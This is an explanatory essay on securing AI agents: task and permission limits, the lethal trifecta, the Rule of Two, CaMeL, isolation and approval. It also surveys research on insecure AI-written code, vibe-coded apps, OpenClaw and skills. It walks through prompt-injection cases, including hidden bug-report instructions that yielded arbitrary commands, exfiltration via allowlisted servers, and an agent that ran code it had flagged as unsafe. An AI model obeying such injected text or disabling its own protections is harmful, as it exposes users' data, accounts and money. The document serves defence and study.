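Most of the work of protecting an agent is ordinary computer security, much of it older than language models. The builder decides what the agent is for, withholds whatever it doesn't need, and makes sure that one mistake can't spread. This work is P, the amount by which a secured agent costs more than a careless one. It has eight parts, roughly in this order:

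1. Fix the task.
2. Cut the permissions to what the task needs.
3. Keep untrusted material apart from the authority to act.
4. Isolate the place where the agent runs.
5. Limit its credentials and outgoing connections.
6. Require approval for actions that nobody can undo.
7. Keep logs and backups out of its reach.
8. Test all of this, and test it again after every change.

A shop owner who sells ceramics online, for example, might get about 40 e-mails a day. One evening she connects an agent to her whole mailbox, to a browser logged in to her suppliers' websites, and to the shop's payment account. The agent immediately starts answering customers, ordering packing material and paying invoices, even though she has done none of the eight things on the list.

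### The task and the permissions

The owner has to define the agent's task narrowly enough to settle cases she hasn't thought of. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives an example of a task defined too loosely. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be acceptable, so the payment passes every check, even though nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract.

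"Handle my e-mail" leaves such cases open, whereas "draft replies to questions about orders, deliveries and returns" settles most of them. The owner needs to know her shop to write the second instruction, but she doesn't need to know about computers. The drawback is that she has to keep doing everything else herself. If she describes the task too loosely, the agent fails by doing something nobody asked for, which looks like initiative because it seems sensible.

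The task then determines the permissions. OpenAI advises companies to approve individual actions, not whole services, because searching records, changing them and sending them outside carry different risks. The shop owner could give the agent a folder of customer enquiries instead of the whole mailbox, and let it read and draft but not send. If her mail service grants drafting and sending only as a single permission, somebody has to program the harness to withhold the login from the model and give it only a drafting tool. An owner who can't program would need to find a product that already does this.

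Permissions that are too narrow cause an error, which leads the owner to widen them, but excess permissions cause no error. So anyone who adjusts the settings until the agent runs will probably give it more permissions than the task needs.

More detailed permission settings don't always make an agent more secure. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*. They found access rules for the whole installation, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which ones take precedence. A user can write a policy that passes an audit but doesn't do what the user meant. Permissions can also widen after setup. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write.

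### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Letting the mail assistant read the inbox also lets strangers write to the model. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a message that claims Willison wants his password-reset e-mails forwarded to a certain address and asks his assistant to delete them from the inbox afterwards. Many online services let anyone who receives the account owner's mail set a new password. If the shop owner's agent obeyed such a message, the sender could take over her supplier accounts without touching her computer.

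Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three capabilities that makes this kind of theft possible:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to send information out, such as an e-mail, a request to a web address or a link for the user to click.

The thief needs all three: private data to steal, untrusted content to carry the instruction to the agent, and a way to send the data out. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a running collection of such cases, argues that the way out is generally the easiest to remove, because removing it reduces the agent's usefulness the least.

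The trifecta describes theft and leaves out other damage. An agent with no way to send data can still delete the mailbox or pay a forged invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
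- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work on its own. It needs supervision, such as a person who approves what it does.

Meta applies the rule to an e-mail agent and describes three designs. The agent can read mail only from trusted senders, it can work without sensitive data (in a test environment, for example), or it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The ceramics seller's agent has to read mail from strangers and needs the order records to answer them, so a person has to check its drafts.

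Applying the rule takes no programming, but the developer has to know what counts as untrusted. A supplier's PDF, a product review and a calendar invitation all do, because somebody else wrote them. The limit also applies only within a single session. If the agent keeps notes, an instruction it picks up in a session where it can do no harm may still be there when it next has access to the accounts. Meta itself warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance because the user confirms a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes.

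A successful injection can be hard to notice because the agent may also do what the user asked. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a small system of cooperating agents, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie. The system sent Julie the summary and also sent a copy to an outside address.

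### Designs that limit injection by construction

The Rule of Two takes abilities away from the whole agent. Several designs instead let the agent keep its abilities but prevent untrusted text from controlling how it uses them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such patterns. All six require that untrusted input, once the agent has read it, cannot trigger harmful actions.

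The strictest pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. Text injected into the results therefore can't influence the model, but the model also can't read a customer's letter. A looser pattern has the agent settle its plan before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient or a step, although it can still change what the message says.

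CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known elaborate version. It divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted material. It writes a short program that does the job.
2. An interpreter, the ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
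3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design built on CaMeL, explains. It can check these labels before every tool call and refuse the call.

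Suppose the shop owner asks the agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest e-mail and forward it to a customer. A malicious e-mail could make the second model return a false date, but it couldn't add a payment to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before either model read the e-mail.

This protection makes the agent less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, tested it with five models on 112 tasks from a benchmark about industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to plan before seeing the data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program, so it can't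 add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can. Someone also has to document in advance what every tool returns, because the planning model writes code to handle results it hasn't seen.

On a separate benchmark with 949 attacked runs per model, injections succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. In every attack that still worked, one agent treated a piece of text as untrusted data but then put it into its instructions to another agent, which trusted everything in them. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap in a successor, multi-CaMeL, which gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. None of the attacks succeeded against it, and it reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

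The fall from 12.9 per cent isn't good evidence of CaMeL's value for current models, because that average comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6 per cent). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without extra protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may be because the benchmark's attacks are weak. They note that more adaptive attackers in a large competition succeeded against every leading model tested. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

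These tests also left out the label checks in step 4. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halves CaMeL's usefulness on a banking benchmark, and that secrets can still leak past its labels. The paper proposes a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that its labels work as intended. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its label checks off, and it resisted attack in all but 2 of the 1,296 runs in which it was attacked. The researchers were comparing their own design with a rival's, on a single set of tasks.

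Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an e-mail assistant would lose little usefulness by planning its actions first, because the contents of a message should rarely affect which actions it takes. But a hidden instruction in a customer's message could still make the agent include private information in its reply, perhaps encoded in invisible characters. Even a good design of this kind needs further protection, and building one from scratch takes specialist skill.

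### Isolation, credentials and outgoing connections

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, on two proprietary agent products. They found out what can happen when an injection succeeds and there are few other defences.

One product helps developers repair bugs in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone can report a bug in an open project. When the project's owner puts a special tag on the report, the agent reads it, studies a copy of the code and proposes a repair. Its developers had limited its command line to an approved list of commands, banned certain options of those commands and blocked it from redirecting output.

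The testers wrote bug reports containing instructions for the agent, hidden with formatting that GitHub doesn't display. A project owner would see a harmless report while the agent received the full text. When a report contradicted the code, the agent often relied on the report. The restrictions on the command line also failed, because two utilities on the approved list can start other programs. For one of these utilities, the developers had banned the obvious option for doing this but missed a less familiar one. The testers could therefore run any command on the machine that hosted the agent. They connected it to an outside server and found that it could reach stored copies of other projects.

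The other product lets customers assemble their own agents, and it offered a tool that runs Python code. When the testers asked for code that would open an outside connection, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also run code from a debugging page without involving the model. The machine running the code could connect to anything on the internet. It held internal certificates and addresses, and it kept data from earlier sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

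The developers of the GitHub assistant relied on user review and pattern matching. They told the testers that a user who tags a report consents to everything the agent does in response. That consent means little if the user can't see the instructions. Pattern matching failed because it compares a command's text with a list, and the same harmful action can be written in many ways. In this product, a match with the approved list also switched off the check for banned commands, so the testers could attach a banned command to an approved one.

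Two products tested by one team don't show how common such failures are. The testers also had the source code of the GitHub assistant, although they think a determined outsider could have worked out the same things without it. But the results show that a professional team with formal reviews can put real effort into P and still produce an agent that is not secured.

Isolation would have limited the damage in both cases. The builder can run the agent in a container (a sealed-off set of programs and files on a shared computer), in a virtual machine or on separate hardware. Eykholt and colleagues also recommend removing unnecessary tools and secrets from that environment. Somebody used to containers could probably set up a simple one in an afternoon, but most shop owners have never seen one. An isolated agent also can't reach files on the owner's computer, which is inconvenient if the job involves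 them. A mail assistant doesn't need a command line, so an owner who has cut its permissions well has much less to isolate.

OpenAI recommends credentials that expire soon and work only for the task at hand. Willison suggests that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to accounts with strict spending limits and no access to live systems. For the shop, the equivalent would be a separate payment card with a low limit.

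A list of approved destinations can restrict an agent's outgoing connections, but data can still leak through destinations that seem safe, and the leak looks like normal traffic. Willison describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, that worked because the agent's list included Anthropic's own servers. The attacker's instructions contained a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. Without approval, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send e-mail only to the user's own inbox, but those messages could contain images from outside addresses, and opening a message sent data to whoever ran the address.

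Blocking more of an agent's connections also prevents it from doing more useful work. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests, which leaves attackers fewer ways to extract data through injected instructions. The company's head of security said the setting was not meant for everyone because it reduces functionality, and recommended it for people at elevated risk.

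### Approval

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions takes almost no skill, but it often works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, once per session, replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

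The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had a reason to favour its own product, an automatic classifier that checks each action in place of the user and blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even if the experiment exaggerates the difference, asking users to approve actions doesn't limit an agent much when most of them click through the prompts.

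Users look more closely at the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They reject 39 per cent of them, although many of those rejections probably concern quality rather than safety. Approval seems to work better when requests are rare and concern something the person can judge. The shop owner, for example, can judge a reply about a broken teapot far better than most people can judge their fiftieth computer command of the day. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, what it changes and where any data will go, not just the name of a familiar service.

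The builder has to choose which actions need the owner's approval. Payments, deletions and outgoing messages are good candidates because they are hard to reverse. Requiring approval for more than these wastes time and trains the owner to click without reading. If she approves a harmful action, the records show only that she agreed to it.

### Logs, backups and tests

Logs help the owner notice an attack and backups help them recover, but neither stops it. The IBM testers found that the products didn't always record the agent's reasoning and actions. Existing monitoring on the host's systems also missed malicious activity because the commands came from a trusted internal machine.

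An agent that can change its own records may destroy evidence of what it did. OpenClaw normally runs with all the privileges of the person who installed it, and its main session has no sandbox by default. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an injected instruction could lead it to change its own configuration and switch off its protections. It could also edit logs or delete backups in any folder its user can change. The owner can guard against this by keeping copies of both in an account for which the agent has no password. This requires a small fee and perhaps an hour of work, and the agent remains just as useful. She has to try restoring a copy, because otherwise she won't notice a fault until she needs the backup. She also needs to know how to stop the agent and how to revoke its access, because its existing logins may keep working after it stops.

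Tests have to include attacks as well as normal work. The GitHub assistant's approved list came from the commands it had used most often in benchmark tests. The developers could learn from this which commands were useful, but not what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI recommends hiding harmful instructions in useful material and checking whether the barrier stops them. The shop owner can send herself an e-mail that tells the assistant to forward the latest invoices. If the assistant has no permission to send e-mail, the attack will fail however the model responds.

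Such home-made tests don't reveal much about an attacker who keeps changing the wording. Large companies pay specialists to act as that attacker. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier missed 7 per cent of these attacks, down from 12 per cent.

### No reliable general defence

As of late 2026, no defence against prompt injection is reliable enough to let an agent read anything, keep all its powers and act without supervision. But models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* describes a test from early 2026 in which 91 per cent of injections succeeded against OpenClaw running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In July, Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, on current coding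 agents. None succeeded against three recent Claude models with a protective classifier on, and an average of 0.09 per cent succeeded with it off. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a comparable protection, 5.83 per cent succeeded. The two tests used different attacks, so they don't measure progress directly.

No successes in 720 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't rule out risk. The attempts were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios, and because repetitions of a scenario are so similar, it is safer to count only 72 trials. With no successes in 72 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tried 50 independent messages would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. The testers had also refined their attacks against an older Claude model, while a real attacker could refine them against the current one.

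Within weeks, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he says defeats the classifier 80 per cent of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a hidden instruction. It ran a malicious file without detecting what the file would do, though the distinction hardly matters to the victim. In a few runs the agent detected the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but the classifier blocked the agent's attempt.

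Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. Willison considers even 99 per cent a failing grade in security, since an attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. That standard is reasonable for an agent that can empty a bank account, but too strict for one whose worst failure would do little harm.

### The shop owner's assistant, restricted

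Suppose the shop owner starts again. The new agent can read the folder of customer enquiries, look up orders, and write drafts in plain text, without images or links. It has no browser and no access to payments, and she sends every reply herself. The table compares what she could lose.

| What is at risk | Full mailbox, browser and payments | Reading and drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Private mail and customer data | Anything in the mailbox, after one successful injection | Details of enquiries and orders, if she sends a draft that contains them |
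| Supplier and website accounts | Any account whose password-reset messages go to the mailbox | Nothing, because the agent can't see those messages |
| Money | Whatever the payment account allows, through an error or a forged invoice | Nothing directly, though a misleading draft could cost her a refund |
| Stored mail | Everything the agent can delete | Nothing |
| Reputation | Any number of messages in her name before she notices | A bad reply that she overlooks |

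The restriction takes up some of her time every day. If she sends 40 replies a day and needs three minutes to write each one herself, they take two hours. If she needs 30 seconds to check and send a draft, they take 20 minutes, or 100 hours over a year of 300 working days. With these invented figures, the restricted agent saves her five-sixths as much time on replies as the unrestricted one would. She also has to order packing material and pay invoices herself, and customers who write at night get no answer until morning.

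She still has to check the drafts. After months of good ones, she may stop reading them closely, as Anthropic's testers did within a single session. But each draft she approves carelessly now sends only one message to one customer, and that message can contain only information the agent can read. Because the possible loss is small and known, this assistant qualifies as secured.

### A narrow agent and a general assistant

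To secure the restricted assistant, the owner has to describe the job clearly, choose a few permissions carefully and regularly read messages before sending them. With a product that offers the right settings, P might be a day's work plus those 20 minutes a day. Without such a product, the owner would have to pay a programmer to write and maintain the harness.

A general assistant that reads whatever arrives and acts on it unsupervised has all three properties in Meta's rule. Meta concedes that some of the most sought-after uses are hard to fit within the rule's limit, such as background work where stopping for approval would be disruptive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees while they rely on current language models. More work on security makes a successful attack less likely, but it doesn't limit the possible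 loss to a small, known amount.

The owner of such an assistant can still put a low cap on her losses by running it on a separate computer, with its own mailbox, no customer records and a prepaid card with little money on it. But the assistant then couldn't do much of the work she wanted it for.

S therefore depends on the job. For an agent that drafts replies, S is modest, and D is almost certainly higher for an outsider who wants to attack a well-defended organisation. For a general assistant with valuable access and no supervision, nobody currently knows of any amount of work that would meet the standard, so S has no known finite value and the claim that D > S fails.

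## What inexperienced developers build with AI tools

The shop owner could secure a narrow assistant because she knew what to restrict. The reply about inexperienced developers assumes that most people in her position don't know, or don't bother. Its supporters usually draw on three kinds of evidence:

- tests of the code that AI models write;
- audits of applications that people have built by vibe coding;
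- observations of how people configure the agents they run.

These are distinct: a web shop with a security hole in its login page isn't a careless agent, and a model can write insecure code for an expert as well as for a beginner. Only the way agents are configured shows directly whether builders stop at C or go on to P, and the data on this is the most limited.

### Code that AI models write

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that they later presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Its 186 tasks come from open-source projects in which a programmer once added a feature with a security flaw and somebody later repaired it. The researchers built each task in four steps:

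1. They found the repair and went back to the version of the project just before it, which still had the flaw.
2. They had an AI agent delete the flawed feature and write a request for it. The request describes what the feature should do, not how to make it safe.
3. They collected two sets of tests from the project. Functional tests check that the feature works, and security tests, which came with the repair, check that the flaw is gone.
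4. They kept the task only if the flawed version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both.

The agent under test gets the project with the feature removed and has to rebuild it. One task is the function that checks a visitor's password in Django, widely used software for building websites. If an account has no usable password, Django's secure version still runs a dummy check, so that the reply always takes about the same time. An agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a function that returns immediately in that case. The code works, but an attacker who times the replies can find out which usernames exist.

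Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness solved the most tasks, producing working code for 57.0 per cent of them. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8 per cent of tasks, so 79.3 per cent of its working solutions had a security flaw. Gemini 3 Pro in the same harness most often produced code that was both working and secure, doing so for 12.9 per cent of tasks, compared with an average of 8.4 per cent across all twelve combinations of model and harness.

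The agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. The researchers then gave Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent two stronger kinds of hint.

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent first picks the likely types of flaw from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the type of flaw | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

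In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues summarise this as a loss of up to 7 points of function for a gain of about 3 points of security. That is accurate but combines two experiments. The agent lost 7 points only when it chose the flaw types itself. When the researchers named the type, it lost 1.6 points of function and gained 3.3 of security. Either security gain amounts to five or six tasks out of 186, each attempted once, so chance could explain much of it. Even when the agent knew what type of flaw to avoid, nearly three-quarters of its working solutions were insecure.

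Newer models do much better. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for programmers, runs its own version of the benchmark. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that in September 87.2 per cent of the solutions from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 worked and 37.4 per cent were secure. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 82.1 and 34.1 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because the company leaves out tasks whose security tests are unreasonably strict and doesn't count solutions that a model seems to have remembered from its training data (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). Excluding these remembered solutions lowers the secure score of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, from 46.4 to 32.4 per cent.

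A fairer starting point is Endor Labs' own test of Claude Sonnet 4 in the Claude Code harness, which *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) lists at 6.1 per cent secure. That test didn't go through the later checks for remembered solutions, but it suggests roughly a sixfold improvement between a model from May 2025 and one from September 2026. The harness also affects the score, though few beginners would think to choose a tool on that basis. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 19.6 per cent in Claude Code and 29 per cent in Cursor, another coding tool.

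Even so, 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions (57 per cent) were insecure, and Haynes points out that nobody can tell which ones without checking them all. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each, the checking costs $7,800, compared with $672 for running the model. The half hour is an assumption, and Endor Labs sells products that promise to reduce such work. But the calculation shows that most of P for AI-written code lies in checking it. That requires someone who understands security, so a beginner can't do it however much time they have.

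None of these results shows that AI models write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that a human programmer had got wrong, so the programmers' first attempts would all fail the security tests. The researchers don't report how often other programmers would succeed at the same tasks. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks can't fairly compare people and agents because they don't recreate the situations in which people introduced the flaws.

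### Applications on the public internet

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied projects that people had published on GitHub. They searched for traces left by two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable, which builds whole applications from a description, and found 74,800 projects. After removing those that were trivial, poorly documented or extremely large, they kept a project only if an AI had made the first contribution, at least 90 per cent of all contributions and at least 90 per cent of the code.

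That left 9,041 applications. For half of them, the first and last changes were at most 8.4 days apart. About 96 per cent were web applications, and 984 of these were running on the public internet. Deng and colleagues examined 200 of those 984, chosen at random.

Four combinations of AI tools audited each application and produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Merging the duplicates left 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent traced whether a visitor could exploit each one and sent harmless probes to the live sites, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently checked every remaining case and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. To check for missed flaws, two security researchers who hadn't helped design the process audited 20 applications without seeing its results and found nothing it had missed.

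Of the 200 applications, 182 (91 per cent) had at least one flaw, which puts the true share among all 984 at roughly 86 to 94 per cent. That count includes minor flaws such as incomplete logging, but the researchers rated 66 per cent of the flaws high or critical. The most common type, found in 64 per cent of the applications, was broken access control, in which an application fails to check whether visitors are entitled to what they ask for. One of these applications, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large amount of customer information, and another flaw let outsiders take full control of its backend, the part that runs on the server.

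Deng and colleagues also worked out how each flaw got into the code. They attributed 55.5 per cent to what they call hidden security rules, requirements that the user never mentions because the application works without them. For example, the server has to check permissions because a visitor can bypass any check that runs in the browser. Another 14.7 per cent came from designs meant only for a demonstration, and 8.4 per cent from fixes that removed an error message by weakening a protection. Some flaws came from unfinished work. In one live application, the login page looked up the visitor's e-mail address and logged them in, and a note in the code said to add the password check later. An owner who tests that page by logging in won't notice the flaw, because the login works.

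The study had no comparison group of applications written by people. Deng and colleagues cite reference figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, which found broken access control in 3.74 per cent of applications, but they warn against comparing this directly with their 64 per cent because the methods and kinds of application differ too much. The sample is also limited to two tools and to projects whose owners published the code.

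Most of these applications probably contain no agent, but they are weak targets for attackers' agents, so they lower r, the cost of reaching a weak target. Lovable reported in early 2026 that its users were creating more than 100,000 new applications a day. That figure is the company's own, and many of the applications surely never get a visitor, but even a small fraction of them would add many weak targets in a year.

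### Moltbook

An OpenClaw agent built Moltbook, a vibe-coded discussion site where other people's agents had accounts. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written a single line of its code. Krebs on Security quotes him as saying that he had a vision for the technical architecture and AI made it a reality. Within a week, agents had posted more than 100,000 messages. One agent reportedly found a bug in the site's code and posted about it, and others wrote and applied a fix.

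Nobody had repaired Moltbook's most serious flaw. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to outsiders and contained about 1.5 million agent credentials, roughly as many as the site had registered agents. These credentials are secrets that agents use to prove their identity to the site, so anyone who copied one could have posted as that agent. Because agents on Moltbook read each other's posts, an attacker could also have put a prompt injection into a post from an account that other agents had dealt with before. The damage would have depended on what the agents that read it were permitted to do.

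The owner of a well-secured agent could do nothing about the open database. Narrow permissions would have protected the owner's files and money, but not the agent's account on somebody else's website.

A similar failure had already occurred on more sites. Deng and colleagues mention an official vulnerability record from 2025 about applications that Lovable generated. The applications worked normally for their users, but their databases lacked adequate rules about which entries each visitor could read, so strangers could read users' data without logging in.

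Moltbook, often the first example in arguments about inexperienced builders, is weaker evidence about inexperience than it seems. In his remark, Schlicht describes how he built the site rather than what he knows, and he credits himself with the architecture. The case does show that a person can launch a site, attract 1.5 million accounts and leave its database open, all within days.

### OpenClaw on people's own computers

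Among the agents themselves, OpenClaw is the best documented. Krebs on Security dates its release to November 2025, but Newport gives 25 January 2026. It was previously called ClawdBot and then Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can manage the inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and use chat services such as Signal, WhatsApp, Discord and Teams. It is meant to act without being asked, using information about its owner's life, whereas most assistants act only on request.

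The IBM researchers found that, by default, the agent has its owner's full privileges and no sandbox. If the owner also connects it to a mailbox and lets it reply, it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Unless the owner changes something, it is a careless agent by definition, and the owner can install it without knowing that.

Owners can isolate OpenClaw, but Krebs on Security observes that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme *Risky Business*, says he wouldn't be comfortable running such an agent without isolating it. His impression, which isn't based on a count, is that a lot of people just start it on their laptops.

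Some owners have made matters worse by leaving OpenClaw's administration page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester and the founder of the security firm DVULN, examined what an outsider can do with a misconfigured page of this kind:

- read the agent's whole configuration file, including every password and key that it uses;
- download months of private messages and attachments from all the connected services;
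- write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name;
- hide or alter messages before the owner sees them.

The intruder can do all of this by exploiting an ordinary mistake in setting up a web page, without prompt injection or any knowledge of AI. The mistake does much more damage with an agent because the agent stores the credentials for so many services in one place. O'Reilly says a cursory search turned up hundreds of servers exposed this way.

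That shows the mistake isn't a rare accident, but we can't calculate a rate without the total number of installations. To use hypothetical numbers, 500 open installations would be 5 per cent of 10,000 but 0.05 per cent of a million. O'Reilly's search would also miss other kinds of carelessness, such as an installation that has no exposed page but reads every stranger's e-mail and runs outside a sandbox.

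### Skills from other people

An owner can also add skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. The widely repeated figure that 26.1 per cent of skills contain a vulnerability comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). In December 2025 they downloaded 42,447 skills from two online marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, those not in English and those whose source had disappeared.

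They checked these automatically in two stages. First, a scanner looked for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or sends data to an outside address, and separate filters looked for things like invisible text and attempts at prompt injection. Together these flagged 12,847 skills. A language model then read each flagged skill in full to check whether the suspicion was justified. This left 8,126 skills, or 26.1 per cent of the 31,132.

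Two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand to test the automated checks. About 87 per cent of the skills the checks flagged as vulnerable were in fact vulnerable, and the checks found about 83 per cent of the vulnerable ones. The language model's answers also varied somewhat when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Allowing for these errors and variations, Liu and colleagues estimate that the true share of vulnerable skills is between 23 and 30 per cent.

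The percentage is reasonably reliable, but it is based on a very broad definition of "vulnerability". The definition covers deliberate malware, careless programming and patterns that could enable harm, such as asking for more permissions than the skill needs or not specifying the exact version of other software it relies on. It also covers security testing tools, which have to do dangerous things to be useful. Without these tools, the share is 24.8 per cent.

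Liu and colleagues found high-severity patterns, which they regard as strong signs of malicious intent, in 5.2 per cent of skills. But they assigned a severity to each pattern in advance rather than judging the intent behind each skill. Downloading a script from the internet and running it counts as high severity, though some honest developers do it too. So the survey doesn't show that a quarter of skills are malicious, or even that 5.2 per cent are.

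The survey also doesn't show how often people install the flawed skills, because it counts a skill that nobody uses the same as a popular one. It doesn't cover ClawHub, the public collection of skills for OpenClaw, so its percentage can't be applied to OpenClaw users. It does show that an owner who adds several skills without reading them has a good chance of adding a flawed one. If each skill has a 26.1 per cent chance of being flawed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five is flawed is 1 − 0.739⁵, or about 78 per cent. Reading skills first is a realistic precaution for someone who knows what to look for, since nearly nine in ten consist only of instructions in ordinary language. Skills that also contain scripts, which a beginner can't read, had about twice the odds of a vulnerability.

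### How much of this is inexperience?

The studies don't test whether a developer's inexperience makes their products insecure, since neither compared novices with experts. SusVibes measures models working on requests in a fixed form, with no human developer involved. Deng and colleagues selected applications by the share of code that an AI had written, so an application by a senior engineer who let Claude Code write everything would qualify alongside a beginner's.

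An experiment by Deng and colleagues comes somewhat closer. They took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline used a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with a short request like one a non-expert might write. They then changed one thing at a time and ran each version three times per flaw, for 210 runs each.

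| Change to the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request plus "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Short request plus "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Security-hardening skill added | 11.9% |
| Short request plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |

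Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, and developers need no knowledge of security to ask for it. This supports the claim that security takes little effort. The result seems to conflict with SusVibes, where much more specific hints barely helped, although Deng and colleagues tested newer models on different tasks. They also don't report whether the extra caution broke any features, as it did in SusVibes.

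The remaining risk adds up over a whole application. Suppose a project has six opportunities for a flaw, which is the median number of flaws among the vulnerable applications. If each opportunity produces a flaw 25.7 per cent of the time, about 83 per cent of such projects will have at least one. At 11 per cent, about half still will. This is only a rough illustration, because it assumes that the flaws are independent and that the 70 in the experiment are typical, but it explains how many applications can still have a flaw after a large improvement in each part.

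The most surprising result is that the detailed request, which looked the most professional, brought the flaw back in nearly half the runs. After reading the agents' working notes, the researchers concluded that detailed instructions led the agent to follow the specification literally and left less room for its own judgement about security. A developer who writes a thorough specification and doesn't check the result could therefore end up with a less secure application than a beginner who writes one vague sentence. However, the study didn't test experts. The researchers wrote all the requests themselves and deliberately left out the security requirement, the detail a security expert would be most likely to include.

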